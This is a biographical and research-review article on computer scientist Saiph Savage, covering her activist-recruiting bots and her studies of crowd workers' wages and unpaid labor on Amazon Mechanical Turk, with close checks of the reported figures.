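# Saiph Savage: career and research, from UC Santa Barbara to Northeastern's Civic AI Lab

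## Education, academic posts and collaborators

Saiph Savage is a Mexican computer scientist and an assistant professor at Northeastern University in Boston, where she directs the Civic A.I. Lab. She works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and the design of systems around them. Her early research dealt mostly with people who organize on social media. Much of it falls under civic technology, which is software that helps citizens organize or deal with government. Since about 2017, a growing share of her research has dealt with people who do small paid jobs online, many of which support AI systems. The csauthors.net bibliography *Saiph Savage* lists at least 71 papers between 2010 and 2025.

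Crowd work consists of small paid tasks, such as labeling an image, handed out online to many people at once. Most of Savage's wage studies took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a large marketplace for this work. A person or company that posts tasks on MTurk is called a requester, and one unit of paid work is a HIT, short for "human intelligence task". A worker picks a HIT from a list and submits the completed work, which the requester either approves and pays for or rejects without paying. Many HITs are data work, also known as data enrichment, which means preparing, labeling and checking the data and outputs of AI systems. Madelaine Millar wrote in *Faculty research on AI and invisible labor honored for critical real-world impact* that a single algorithm needs thousands of pieces of data, each cleaned and labeled by a person.

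Gig work is the wider category, covering any paid jobs that people get one at a time through a platform, including driving and freelancing. *Human-centered computing and the future of work*, a 2015 dissertation from UC Irvine, treats MTurk, Uber and the errand service TaskRabbit together as online labor markets, where take-home pay is often low and workers have little say over how the market runs. For many people the work is a sideline. In 2022 Savage helped run a workshop at which crowd workers from Africa spoke about their jobs, and she reported on it in *Human Centered AI Live Stream*, on her blog littlesaiph (2022). The workers valued the extra income and liked contributing to something larger, such as self-driving cars. They also described unpaid training sessions that might not be worth the time.

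### UNAM, Santa Barbara and Intel

Savage earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), according to WVU Today's *WVU's Savage named under 35 innovator by MIT Technology Review* (2018), which does not give the year. Her earliest listed paper, from 2008, was about using the Nintendo Wii's handheld controller as a therapy device for stroke survivors with a weakened arm. Its lead author was Ron Leder, one of four people Savage later thanked for getting her into computer science.

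By 2010 Savage was publishing with Xifeng Yan, who later served on her doctoral committee at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). Her adviser there was Tobias Höllerer, whose Four Eyes Laboratory is named for imaging, interaction and innovative interfaces. Höllerer became known for his work in augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on a view of the real world. In his *Research Summary*, he dates his turn toward visual analysis and decision support, including work on social networks, to the years after 2012. Savage's topics are closer to this later work. The two regularly wrote together, about a system that recommends places based on a person's location and context (2011), an orchestra controlled by a crowd (2013) and a tool for visualizing one's audience on social media (2014).

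Savage's committee approved her dissertation, *Understanding and Engaging Online Audiences*, in June 2015; its title page is dated September 2015. Savage (2015) argues that most software for reaching people online copies the habits of marketing. Such tools ask users to specify their audience in advance, which works for advertisers with market research but poorly for ordinary people. She studied three settings, ranging from friendly to dangerous: Facebook users who tag friends in their posts; an online community that argued about politics, gay rights and racism; and an armed movement against drug cartels, along with its online followers. In the online community, the most popular content usually came from authors who adapted their self-presentation to what the audience cared about. The work produced two prototypes: Hax, which shows users which people might be relevant to a given post or project,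 and Botivist, which recruits volunteers with social media bots.

Savage spent much of her doctorate at Intel. The CV in her dissertation lists her as a technical intern in Hillsboro, Oregon, from June to September 2011, and then as a research intern at Intel Labs until September 2013, in a group that studied how people interact with technology. She also co-founded Gifiniti, a Santa Barbara venture that the CV lists only from January to June 2012. In September 2014 she returned to the Four Eyes Laboratory as a research assistant.

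During this period, Savage also took part in Stanford's Crowd Research initiative, which designed Daemo, a crowd marketplace meant to be self-governing and centered on workers. In her thesis acknowledgments, she credits her collaborators there with motivating her to finish.

### West Virginia, Microsoft and Northeastern

In the same acknowledgments, Savage thanks Höllerer for watching her grow into a researcher "and now professor", so she probably had a faculty post by the time the dissertation appeared. The first firm date for her post at West Virginia University (WVU) is slightly later, from the Journal of International Affairs' author note *Saiph Savage*. The note, for an issue published in 2016–17, lists her as an assistant professor at WVU, director of its Human Computer Interaction (HCI) Laboratory and adjunct faculty at UNAM. According to MIT Technology Review's speaker page *Saiph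 Savage*, she opened up HCI as an area at WVU.

Savage described the lab's work in an April 2018 interview with WVU Magazine, *If you aren't creating deadly artificial intelligence in here, what do you do ...?* Her students had analyzed posts from Reddit, Twitter and Snapchat to learn how Donald Trump's supporters organized during the 2016 election. They found that users who clearly explained their political position and what they wanted others to do mobilized more people than those who were vague, though the interview includes no figures. Other projects dealt with online learning and devices for people with disabilities. Asked whether AI would take people's jobs, Savage answered that it was creating new kinds of jobs, and that researchers had concentrated on improving AI while neglecting the people who keep it running.

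The lab's setting shaped some of its work. WVU's engineering school, Statler College, worked with local libraries to help rural adults build digital skills, according to its page *Rural Workforce Development through Online Programming*. Khoury College's *A.I. to Empower Displaced Rural Workers* describes a related project between WVU, Carnegie Mellon, Pennsylvania State University and the University of Pennsylvania. Its partners included the public library in Rupert, West Virginia. The plan was for participants to start with basic computer skills, move on to working with AI tools and then to more creative work, and earn money from crowd work along the way.

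Sources differ on Savage's posts from 2018 to 2021. A 2024 biographical sketch on the Universidad de Sonora's site lists her as a senior software engineer at Microsoft from 2018 to 2020 and a professor at Northeastern from 2021, but doesn't mention WVU. In November 2018, however, a WVU Today article on her award from MIT Technology Review's Spanish-language edition described her as an assistant professor at WVU with a named faculty fellowship. The MIT Technology Review speaker page for a 2021 conference still listed her as running the WVU lab.

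Savage worked at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, according to several biographies, but the dates are unclear. Her 2015 CV lists no Microsoft job. An author biography in The Conversation includes her MIT Technology Review award, so it dates from 2018 or later, and it lists WVU as her current employer and Bing as a past one. Savage most likely kept her WVU appointment during some or all of the Microsoft job, on leave or part-time. However, none of these biographies describes such an arrangement, and the 2024 sketch may have the years slightly wrong.

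A 2021 start at Northeastern looks sounder. Khoury College, the university's computer science school, published *Khoury welcomes new faculty hires for 2020-21* (2020) in May 2020. The list included one person who would not arrive until fall 2021, and Savage was not on it. The paper on unpaid labor that Millar reported on appeared in October 2021, and in her article on its award Savage is already a Khoury assistant professor. The 2021 speaker page may just have lagged behind the move. The month remains unknown. At Northeastern she has since won a CAREER Award from the National Science Foundation, as Northeastern Global News reported in *How do we protect workers' rights in the age of AI?*

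Savage was also a visiting professor at Carnegie Mellon's Human-Computer Interaction Institute while at WVU, at some point in or after 2018. The 2021 speaker page lists it as a past position. She also held a post at the University of Washington. *Saiph Savage*, a profile from the peace-building organization IFIT, includes Washington among the places where she has taught, and the Inter-American Development Bank's author note, also titled *Saiph Savage*, includes it among those where she has worked. Neither gives a job title or a year.

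### The Civic Innovation Lab and the Civic A.I. Lab

Savage maintained her connection to UNAM. After her time there as adjunct faculty, she co-directed its Civic Innovation Lab, for a while alongside her job at Northeastern. Georgetown Law's biography *Saiph Savage* lists her posts at both universities.

Other biographies are less precise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dr. Saiph Savage* describes her as an assistant professor at Northeastern and "the director of the Civic Innovation Lab" without linking the lab to UNAM, so a reader would naturally assume it is at Northeastern. The MIT Technology Review page calls her both director and co-director of the UNAM lab.

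The Civic A.I. Lab and the UNAM lab are separate organizations, though people have moved from one to the other, which probably makes them harder to tell apart. The Civic A.I. Lab is part of Northeastern, where Khoury College runs it with the College of Engineering, and Savage is the only director named. It works with communities, governments and nonprofit groups to design AI systems for the future of work. Less public information is available about the UNAM lab. The Inter-American Development Bank identified Savage as its co-director when it published her article on using AI to streamline government paperwork, which gives some idea of the lab's concerns. A later author note on AbeBooks, *Saiph Savage*, describes her as a "research collaborator" at UNAM, so the co-directorship may have ended.

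### Long-term collaborators

Norma Elva Chávez of UNAM has written with Savage since 2010, when they published a music mixer for mobile devices and a method for finding frequent routes in GPS data. Their joint work has followed Savage's research from her UNAM years to her present work on labor. They worked on location-based recommendations in 2011, on displays that track what bots and volunteers do together in 2016, and on how Latin American migrants see mobile money in 2017. In 2023 they introduced *La Independiente*, a platform they designed with Latin American women who do crowd work.

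Andrés Monroy-Hernández sat on Savage's dissertation committee. In the acknowledgments, she calls him her mentor and role model and writes that he showed her how she could use her love of her country in her research. Their joint papers reflect this. One from 2014 examined Facebook pages where citizens did their own reporting, and *Participatory Militias* (2015) became the dissertation's chapter on the movement against the cartels. He also co-authored Botivist. Princeton Engineering now lists him as an associate professor of computer science with interests in social computing and the future of work, so he, like Savage, has moved toward labor research.

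Savage's first papers with Jeffrey Bigham of Carnegie Mellon were mainly about accessibility. In 2017 they published *LuzDeploy*, a system for organizing people to install navigation equipment for blind pedestrians, and a short study of how deaf people might control devices by speech. That year they and others also wrote *Subcontracting Microwork*, about crowd workers passing parts of a task to one another. Savage says that paper grew out of CrowdCamp, a kind of hackathon at a crowdsourcing conference. From 2018 Bigham co-wrote most of her studies of what MTurk workers earn.

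Claudia Flores-Saviaga studied computer systems engineering in Mexico and earned master's degrees at the Monterrey Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon. Her Khoury College profile describes her as Savage's doctoral student, with research on AI, crowdsourcing and disinformation. She was first author of *Mobilizing the Trump Train* (2018), about collective action in a political trolling community, and *Datavoidant* (2022), about an AI system for addressing political topics that have little reliable information on social media. For her thesis, she researched how to organize crowds to detect manipulative content. She has since worked with Savage on AI tools for freelancers and for programmers with visual impairments.

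Carlos Toxtli was the first of these collaborators to work with Savage. He co-authored the 2008 paper on the Wii controller, more than a decade before he became her student at Northeastern. He studied computer engineering at UNAM and took further degrees in computer science, business and innovation. On his homepage, he describes working on websites for United Nations agencies, on several start-ups, and at Google, where he built software to synchronize content on more than two million tablets for Mexican schoolchildren.

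He then went to WVU as a visiting scholar and doctoral student, where he built bots and a system that flags unfair reviews of gig workers. During an internship at Microsoft Research, he worked under Monroy-Hernández and Justin Cranshaw on a bot that helps teams delegate tasks, which led to a 2018 paper. Khoury College's profile *Carlos Toxtli-Hernandez* gives 2021 as the start of his doctoral work under Savage, but since he had already studied at WVU, that is more likely the year he moved to Northeastern. He was first author of *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, which appeared in 2021. By fall 2022 he was teaching at Clemson University, where he became an assistant professor with his own lab. He and Savage still publish together, most recently in 2024 on a tool for crowd workers that accounts for cultural differences in how people treat time.

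## Bots that recruit volunteers, and the MIT Technology Review award

Savage's bots grew out of work on a smaller problem, how to choose which friends to ask a question. A Facebook user with a question could post it to everyone, or spend hours sorting friends into lists that soon went out of date. *Visualizing and Verifying Directed Social Queries* (Forbes, Savage and Höllerer, 2012) describes a system that picks suitable friends for each question. It starts with what the user's friends have "liked" on Facebook. A like is often little more than a name, so the system looks up further text about it on Wikipedia or in a Google product database. A topic model, a statistical method for grouping words that tend to occur together, then turns this text into a set of shared interests and scores each friend on them. The system scores the question the same way and returns the friends whose scores are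 closest.

Such matches can be wrong, so the interface also shows the likes and keywords behind each one. To see whether people would catch mistakes, the researchers planted two errors. One friend was labeled a computer enthusiast based on likes that had more to do with cooking, and another matched every interest equally well. Everyone in the small test group noticed both, and one person asked whether the second friend was a bot.

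In *Visualizing Targeted Audiences*, Savage, Forbes and colleagues (2014) applied much the same model to Facebook groups, where a user may not know most of the members. Their tool, Hax, displays candidates by interest, on a map, or by how many interested friends they have. The researchers approached ten groups, and only an activist group with more than 2,000 active members agreed to take part. Fifteen members came to the lab and chose people for tasks such as filling an event or spreading an article. All 15 said they had learned new things about the group. But each task ended with a list of names, so the study didn't test whether the people listed would have responded.

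### Botivist

In *Botivist*, Savage, Monroy-Hernandez and Hollerer (2015) described a web tool that lets activists send recruiting messages from Twitter bots and see which wording works best. They presented the paper in 2016 at CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work.

In Data & Society's *Activist bots helpful but missing human love* (2015), the team gave two reasons for using bots. Activists spend a lot of time on people who never join, and some of their work can get them killed. But the team also thought it might matter to people that a bot can't care about them, because activists who report on organized crime usually have strong solidarity with their public.

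The trial's partner was the Grupo de Acción Revolucionaria, a Trotskyist group in Mexico that campaigns against corruption and for workers' rights. Some of its members were engineering students at UNAM, according to Vice's *Revolutionary Communists Will Use These Twitter Bots to Fight Corruption* (2015). Savage wrote the messages and activists corrected them. Monroy-Hernández, then at Microsoft, told Vice that the project was part of his own research agenda.

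Botivist chose people more crudely than Hax did. It looked for people whose public tweets contained the Spanish word for "corruption" or "impunity" and randomly assigned each person to one of four types of message. Once three people were waiting for the same type, a bot mentioned all three in a tweet inviting them to work together. The bots approached each person only once and answered any reply with a stock question, such as how to use Twitter to fight corruption.

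The direct message contained only a question, in Spanish: "Could we collaborate to brainstorm solutions to the problem of corruption?" The other three types added a line of persuasion to the same question. Between April 26 and May 7, 2015, Botivist sent 94 calls of each type, or 376 in all. Each call went to three people, for a total of 1,128, of whom 175 (about 16%) replied.

| Message | Line added to the question | People who replied, out of 282 | Replies per bot tweet | Repliers who stayed on topic |
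|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | 94 (33%) | 81% | 94% |
| Loss | "If not, our cities might suffer!" | 31 (11%) | 30% | 74% |
| Gain | "We might improve our cities!" | 27 (10%) | 43% | 89% |
| Solidarity | "One for all, all for one!" | 23 (8%) | 21% | 82% |

The direct message drew more than half of all the people who replied. The solidarity message came last on replies, although people retweeted and favorited its slogans the most. Its 21% reply rate is a little misleading because the researchers counted the question and the slogan as two tweets. Counting each pair as one tweet gives about 43%, the same as for the gain message.

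Botivist got a good deal of press, including from the BBC and New Scientist, according to the WVU Human Computer Interaction Lab's *Press coverage*. The 81% figure is easy to misread. It is the number of replies divided by the number of tweets the bots sent, including follow-up questions, and one person could reply several times. Vice reported that 81% of users had responded to the direct message, but the real share was a third. The team's own post for Data & Society says that over 80% of Botivist's calls got at least one response, which is impossible with 175 repliers and 376 calls. Savage and colleagues also give 81% as the share of all repliers who stayed on topic, but the rates for the four messages work out to about 88%.

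Botivist assigned people at random, so the comparison between messages is fairly strong. People in the same group of three could see each other's replies, which makes the sample less independent than it looks, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 94 to 31. It's less clear why the direct message did best, since it was also the shortest. The researchers suspect that people distrust a bot that tries to persuade them. They note that over 60% of the off-topic replies to the loss message used the word "bot", but only about eight people went off topic in response to that message.

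The researchers also concluded that some tactics that work for humans fail when bots use them. Their evidence about humans came from earlier studies, many of which looked at face-to-face appeals. They didn't send the same tweets from a human account, so they couldn't separate the effect of using a bot from the effects of Twitter or the topic.

People replied with suggestions, such as being tougher on crime, or retweeted one another, but the study didn't measure whether they went on to volunteer. Many of the people who replied were probably activists already. The researchers compared earlier tweets by people who did and didn't reply, and identified the terms that distinguished each group. Over half of the repliers' terms concerned activism, compared with 6% for the others.

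The trial also did not measure how the bots made people feel. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024), a study of climate protests in 2019, found that contact with bots worsened activists' mood but did not make them less engaged. Those bots were not built to recruit people, but a trial that counts replies would miss this kind of harm. Savage and her co-authors did warn that their results might not carry over to people who speak other languages. Latin Americans had particular reason to be wary of bots, because the winning party in Mexico's 2012 presidential election had used more than 10,000 of them to swamp online discussion.

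### Whether open bots recruit better

MIT Technology Review says on its award page for Savage that the bots that recruited best were the ones that were clearest about their nature and intentions. The Botivist paper doesn't support the claim about their nature, because every account had a picture of a bot and a bio saying it was one, so there were no disguised bots for comparison. The bots didn't differ in openness about their intentions either, since all four messages made the same open request. Savage and colleagues interpret the direct message's success as a preference for transparency, which is plausible, but what they varied was the amount of persuasion.

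The claim appeared before the award, in West Virginia University's *WVU researcher creates Twitter bot platform for activists* (2016), where Savage says that people were happy to deal with bots "as long as they didn't pretend to be human". The article also mentions bots with human personas, which do not appear in the paper. If anything, the replies suggest that the bots' openness about being bots put some people off. "Bots" was the most common word in the off-topic replies, and one person refused to collaborate with bots because of a "cultural bias".

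### The Wikipedia bots

West Virginia University reported that by January 2016 the team was working with the Wikimedia Foundation on bots that recruit volunteers for Wikipedia. The animal-rights group PETA also hoped to use Botivist to find mentors for people who wanted a more animal-friendly lifestyle.

The best-known result was a set of bots that asked Latin American women to contribute to Wikipedia biographies of other successful Latin American women. Savage told MIT Technology Review that Wikipedia had nothing on some subjects. The recruits didn't need to learn how to edit Wikipedia, because another bot handled that. Neither the magazine nor WVU Today reports how many women took part or how many biographies they produced, so these sources don't show how well the bots worked.

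### How political groups mobilize people

Savage also studied groups that were already good at getting people's attention. In *Participatory Militias* (2015), Savage and Monroy-Hernández examined Valor por Michoacán ("Courage for Michoacán"), a Facebook page about the armed self-defense groups that fought the Knights Templar cartel in western Mexico. Its administrators were anonymous and had no official link to the militias. The study's data covered nine months, up to May 2014, and included 6,901 posts and 108,967 comments.

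Most of the posts were news reports, often with a request attached, such as a call to identify burglars from a video or a call for anyone with a gun to come and help the militias. Activity peaked around major offline events, which also brought in newcomers. When the militias took over the cartel's headquarters on February 8, 2014, likes, comments and shares jumped even though the administrators posted no more than usual. The audience responded most to a militia leader nicknamed Papa Smurf, whom the page hardly covered. Savage and Monroy-Hernández conclude that the audience helped define the story of the conflict. The data shows that the administrators did not control what became popular, but it can't show whether anyone acted on the requests.

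Flores-Saviaga, Keegan and Savage (2018), in *Mobilizing the Trump Train*, studied r/The_Donald, a Reddit forum for Donald Trump's supporters that was known for organized trolling. They collected 16.3 million comments from June 2015 to February 2017 and concentrated on the most active 1% of users. About 40% of these had called on the forum to do something, and the researchers sorted them by style:

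- "Historians", about half of the group, explained the political background and then suggested an action. Their calls averaged 2,890 upvotes and 93 comments.
- "Viral News" users posted a link and asked people to spread it. Their calls averaged 2,405 upvotes and 85 comments.
- "Troll Slang" users relied on the forum's in-jokes and averaged 2,330 upvotes and 56 comments.

These figures are the basis for Savage's statement to WVU Magazine that clear explanations mobilize more people. They are averages of upvotes and comments, so they don't measure how many people took the action, such as canceling Netflix. Every call in the comparison also had at least 81 upvotes, so unpopular calls are probably missing.

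The result seems to conflict with Botivist, where the shortest message did best. Perhaps committed members will read a long explanation and strangers won't. But nobody assigned these users a style at random, so the writers or their causes may explain the difference. Flores-Saviaga and colleagues liken the Viral News calls to Botivist's direct message and describe these calls as the best at mobilizing the largest crowds, although their own averages put the Historians ahead.

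The forum had its own bots, which mostly amused existing members. TrumpTrainBot posted 54,540 comments announcing that an imaginary train had sped up, each in response to a reply to the bot or to pro-Trump slang.

### The 2018 award

In 2018 the Spanish-language edition of MIT Technology Review named Savage one of its Innovators Under 35 for Latin America. She won in the Pioneers category, for using social media bots to get people to collaborate on good causes, and was one of nine women on the list, according to WVU Today. The award page lists her organization as Botivist. It does not mention crowd workers, although she was already studying their pay.

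According to the page, President Enrique Peña Nieto's use of bots in his campaign was one of the reasons for the project. By 2018, Savage was working with Peña Nieto's elected successor, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, on a digital strategy that would use blockchain, a kind of shared database, to manage cooperative projects.

MIT Technology Review has honored young innovators since 1999. It publishes a worldwide list of 35 people, as well as regional editions with their own winners. The Latin American edition dates from 2013, according to *MIT Technology Review presents 35 innovators under 35 latam 2020* (2020) by Opinno, the consultancy that helps organize it. WVU Today dates the expansion into Latin America to 2012. The regional list also has 35 places, so calling Savage one of "35 Innovators Under 35" is literally true, but most readers will take that to mean the worldwide list.

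Many later biographies, including MIT Technology Review's own speaker page for Savage, leave out the award's region. Savage (2024) also omits it in her biographical sketch for the Universidad de Sonora, where she writes that the award was for research on civic computing systems in AI. That description is generous, because the bots found people by keyword and replied with stock questions.

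## Measuring what crowd workers earn

Savage's work on paid crowd labor began in 2015 with a design for a fairer marketplace. *Daemo* (Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues, 2015) proposed a site that would divide power between workers and requesters. The paper had about 70 authors, including Savage, Toxtli and Flores-Saviaga. Workers on existing sites complained of low pay and unfair rejections, while requesters often distrusted the results. On Daemo, every job would start with a small trial. A requester with 1,000 images to label might first have three workers label ten, then improve the instructions with their help.

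Users of the Daemo marketplace would elect a board of three workers, three requesters and one researcher to set policy. Gaikwad and colleagues tried this model and two others on their own team for three weeks, and 64% of those who answered a survey afterward preferred the board. They had not yet tested the marketplace with outside workers and requesters, and they reported nothing about pay.

In April 2018, Savage and five co-authors published a paper on MTurk wages at CHI, a leading HCI conference. That same month, WVU Magazine published her remarks about the neglected workers behind AI.

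### The 2018 wage study

Earlier estimates of MTurk wages, mostly between $1 and $6 an hour, relied on what workers said they earned. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) instead used logs from Crowd Workers, a browser plugin that shows workers the hourly rate of a task. Workers chose whether to install it. The plugin recorded when they accepted each HIT and when they submitted it or returned it (gave it up without pay).

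The logs cover 2,676 workers and 3.8 million HITs from September 2014 to January 2017, though most of the activity dates from late 2015 to late 2016. The median worker did about 130 HITs in six hours, while one person did 107,432.

MTurk pays by the task, so the researchers had to convert rewards into hourly wages. For each session of work, they calculated:

Hourly wage = total reward ÷ hours from first acceptance to last submission

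A returned HIT adds time but no reward. To get a worker's overall wage, they averaged the sessions and gave longer ones more weight.

The difficulty is in deciding what counts as working time. Suppose a worker accepts two HITs at 9:00 and submits one at 9:03 and the other at 9:05:30. She then finds a third, which she accepts at 9:06 and submits at 9:10. Each HIT pays 10 cents, so she earns 30 cents in total. Her hourly wage depends on the method:

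| Method | Working time in the example | Wage in the example | Median worker in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the time for each HIT | 12.5 minutes | $1.44 | $1.77 |
| Count overlapping time only once | 9.5 minutes | $1.89 | $2.11 |
| Also count gaps of under a minute | 10 minutes | $1.80 | $1.99 |

The first method counts some minutes twice when workers hold several HITs at once, which makes wages look lower. About 61% of the workers sometimes did this, a common way to keep other people from taking the HITs. The second method fixes the double counting but ignores the pauses between HITs, when workers may be looking for the next one. The third is probably the best, although it still misses any search that takes longer than a minute. The choice of method changes the median wage by only 34 cents, so "about $2 an hour" is a fair summary.

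Returned HITs have a bigger effect on hourly pay. They made up 13% of all HITs but took 45,778 of the 143,981 hours in the logs, or almost a third. Workers earned an average of $95.96 for 54 hours, or $1.78 an hour. Without the time spent on returned HITs, they would have averaged about $2.61 an hour.

That effect may be overstated. The researchers dropped the longest 5% of submitted HITs, since workers might have left some of them unattended, but they didn't do the same for returned HITs. Half of the returned HITs took less than half a minute, yet the average was over six minutes, so forgotten browser tabs may account for some of the lost time. Pauses of under a minute added about 4,600 hours. Rejected work accounted for only 240 hours, but the plugin had recorded the requester's decision for just 30% of HITs.

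Requesters paid an average of $11.58 an hour, far above the median wage of about $2, because this average counts each requester once, however much work they posted. If one requester posts a single task at $20 an hour and another posts 99 tasks of the same length at $2 an hour, the average requester pays $11 an hour, but a worker who does all 100 tasks earns $2.18 an hour. The real logs were even more uneven, with 3,667 requesters who posted one HIT each and one who posted 405,709. The $11.58 average also leaves out returned and unpaid HITs, and some very high rates raise it. The median requester paid $4.57 an hour.

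Much of the worst-paid work was transcribing data, which paid a median of $1.24 an hour, compared with $10.30 for evaluating videos. HITs that required workers to meet a requester's entry requirements paid only slightly more than those that didn't, with medians of $2.63 and $2.45 an hour. HITs with higher rewards tended to pay more per hour, but the link was weak.

Only 111 workers, about 4%, averaged more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. Half of them had done 12 HITs or fewer, so many may have found a few well-paid tasks rather than been experts. The minimum wage is an imperfect comparison because it doesn't cover contractors such as MTurk workers, and the logs did not show which workers lived in the United States.

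A follow-up survey filled part of that gap. *Worker demographics and earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Milland and colleagues, 2019), which Savage again co-authored, found that workers in the United States earned $3.01 an hour on average and those in India $1.41. Some of the same researchers later studied gender. *The Gender Wage Gap in an Online Labour Market* (Adams-Prassl, Hara and colleagues) found that women earned 20% less per hour than men, although they chose similar tasks and had similar experience. Women interrupted their work more often, and the wage gap was mostly among workers with children.

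### The invisible labor study

Invisible labor is unpaid activity that paid work requires, such as searching for tasks or chasing payment. The 2018 study could estimate it only from returned or rejected HITs and short pauses. For *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021), Toxtli, Suri and Savage built a plugin to measure it directly. They recruited 100 workers, partly from participants in their earlier studies, and paid them $10 each to use it for a week. The workers, 45 of whom lived in India and 41 in the United States, completed 40,903 HITs.

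The plugin timed HITs and, separately, visits to other MTurk pages, such as search results, the message form and the earnings dashboard. It counted a visit only while the worker had the page in view and was typing, scrolling or moving the mouse. HITs that workers returned, or that expired before workers could submit them, also counted as invisible labor.

Toxtli and colleagues left out breaks and the time workers spent reading a HIT's instructions, because earlier authors disagree about whether these are part of the paid work. They also left out time on outside forums where workers trade advice. They therefore call their total a lower bound.

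| Type of invisible labor | Examples | Median minutes per day | Mean minutes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Checking earnings, HITs that time out | 13 | 14 |
| Hypervigilance | Searching for HITs, watching requesters' pages | 11 | 28 |
| Lack of guidance | Returning HITs, messaging requesters | 6 | 16 |

Toxtli and colleagues say that payments took the most time, which is true of the medians. The mean time spent on hypervigilance was twice that spent on payments, because a few workers spent far more time on hypervigilance than the rest. These workers kept cycling through requesters' profile pages, apparently to catch new work as soon as it appeared.

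HITs that timed out had the highest median time of any single activity, at 4.5 minutes a day, but only 37% of workers had any. The worst affected were mostly workers who had accepted many HITs at once and couldn't get to them all. Returning HITs took a median of 4.2 minutes a day, and 92% of workers did it.

At least one of the figures for timeouts must be wrong. The researchers give a mean of 32.3 minutes, a median of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, but a mean and a median cannot be more than one standard deviation apart.

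Experience may reduce invisible labor. The 21 workers who had done HITs reserved for MTurk "Masters" spent about 20% of their time on it, compared with 43% for everyone else. Masters may be better at avoiding unpaid work, or they may have access to better tasks.

### Checking the 33% and the $2.83

The study is best known for finding that invisible labor took up 33% of workers' time and lowered the median wage from $3.76 to $2.83 an hour. These figures aren't quite consistent. The median worker spent 67 minutes a day on HITs and 33 minutes on invisible labor, so the 33% is a share of total working time, and losing that share would reduce $3.76 to about $2.52.

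Dividing $3.76 by 1.33 gives $2.83, which would be the right calculation if invisible labor came to 33% of *paid* time, or only 25% of total time. The match may be a coincidence, because Toxtli and colleagues report $2.83 as a median across workers, and the worker with the median wage need not have the median share of unpaid time. But they don't explain the difference.

The $3.76 figure is also puzzling. Median earnings were $8.07 a day and median time on HITs was 67 minutes, which would suggest a wage of over $7 an hour. Dividing one median by another doesn't necessarily give the median wage, but the same calculation gives more than $5 an hour for every group in the researchers' breakdowns by skill, country and gender.

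Toxtli and colleagues checked their $3.76 against $3.18 from the 2018 study, describing the earlier figure as an average wage that ignores unpaid work. The $3.18 is the median for single HITs or sets of overlapping HITs, not for workers, and it includes returned HITs. Hara and colleagues add to the confusion in their introduction by comparing $3.18 with the median worker's $1.77 as though unpaid time explained the whole gap. Both papers found that pay was low and that unpaid work made it lower, but the size of that reduction is much less certain than the drop from $3.76 to $2.83 suggests.

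Before the study, the workers estimated that they spent a median of two hours a day on invisible labor, which was more than the plugin measured. Sixty-three percent considered it too much.

The paper won an Impact Award at CSCW, which Millar says is for work with critical real-world impact. Much of that impact was still to come. Savage told Millar that she wanted workers to be able to use the numbers to tell policymakers how much time and money they were losing.

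### The 2023 letter from Congress

The numbers reached policymakers. On September 13, 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Pramila Jayapal and six colleagues wrote to the heads of nine companies: Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Inflection AI, Scale AI and IBM. They asked how the companies treated the people who label data and rate chatbot answers, including how the companies set pay, whether their time estimates allowed for training, messages and breaks, and whether workers could appeal a suspension to a human. They requested answers by October 11.

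The letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2023), uses both findings. The lawmakers write that the median wage on MTurk "has been estimated at just $1.77 per hour". The statement is accurate, but $1.77 is the lowest of the three medians, and most of the data was about seven years old by then. Their footnote cites the 2019 follow-up rather than the 2018 paper.

The lawmakers also write that "as much as a third" of workers' time goes to unpaid work such as searching for tasks, training and communicating with requesters. "As much as" suggests a maximum, but a third was the median, so about half of the workers in the study lost more than that. Toxtli and colleagues didn't measure training, and each of the two kinds of search they timed took less than a minute. Messages took a median of only 1.9 minutes a day. The lawmakers don't mention HITs that time out or checking earnings.

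The $1.77 already includes the time workers spent on returned HITs, so taking a third off it would count some unpaid work twice.

The Office of Representative Jayapal's *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (2023) repeats both claims. The lawmakers sent the letter on the day several of the companies' leaders were due at a Senate forum on AI.

### Pay for data work since then

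Both studies relied on volunteers from one platform. Hara and colleagues note that very experienced workers may have had little interest in their plugin, and that it couldn't detect people who used scripts to speed up their work. Either problem could make the typical wage look too low. The 2021 sample was small and covered a single week.

Nobody can now repeat the measurements on MTurk. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* reported in August 2026 that Amazon would close the platform permanently on September 30. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) writes that she turned to MTurk in 2015, when an illness forced her to work from home, and relied on it as a full-time job. She says a handful of institutions followed fair-pay guidelines, but the work was typically underpaid. Schlosser (2026) reports in *‘Losing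 a piece of my life’* that the closure caused nostalgia and anxiety on workers' forums.

Some newer evidence comes from other platforms. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, surveyed 911 people in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela who did data work, mostly through Microworkers. Average earnings were $83 a month in Argentina, $112 in Brazil and $70 in Venezuela. These figures are self-reported and come from surveys conducted between 2020 and 2023, so even they are not current.

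The Brazilians worked about 15.5 hours a week, which implies roughly $1.70 an hour. That is close to the old MTurk median, but the comparison is rough because a few people worked and earned far more than the rest. Tubaro and colleagues cite an earlier international survey in which pay averaged $4.70 an hour in North America and $1.33 in Africa, so a single worldwide figure would obscure large regional differences.

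Workers also differ in how much they depend on the money. Most of the Argentines treated data work as a sideline, attractive because it paid in dollars while inflation reduced the value of local wages. In Venezuela, it was the main source of income for three quarters of the workers, and most spent the money on necessities. Their $70 a month was about half the country's average wage.

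## Tools for workers and policy advice at the Civic AI Lab

Savage thinks gig workers should have their own workplace data and AI tools. Unless they keep records themselves, they often can't compare their hours with their earnings or tell whether a pay problem is a one-off error or part of a pattern. She told Northeastern Global News that she wants to start by giving workers that data. She would then give them AI tools that display their problems and suggest solutions, with people making the decisions. She also wants unions and individual workers to know enough about AI to speak up when a system worries them.

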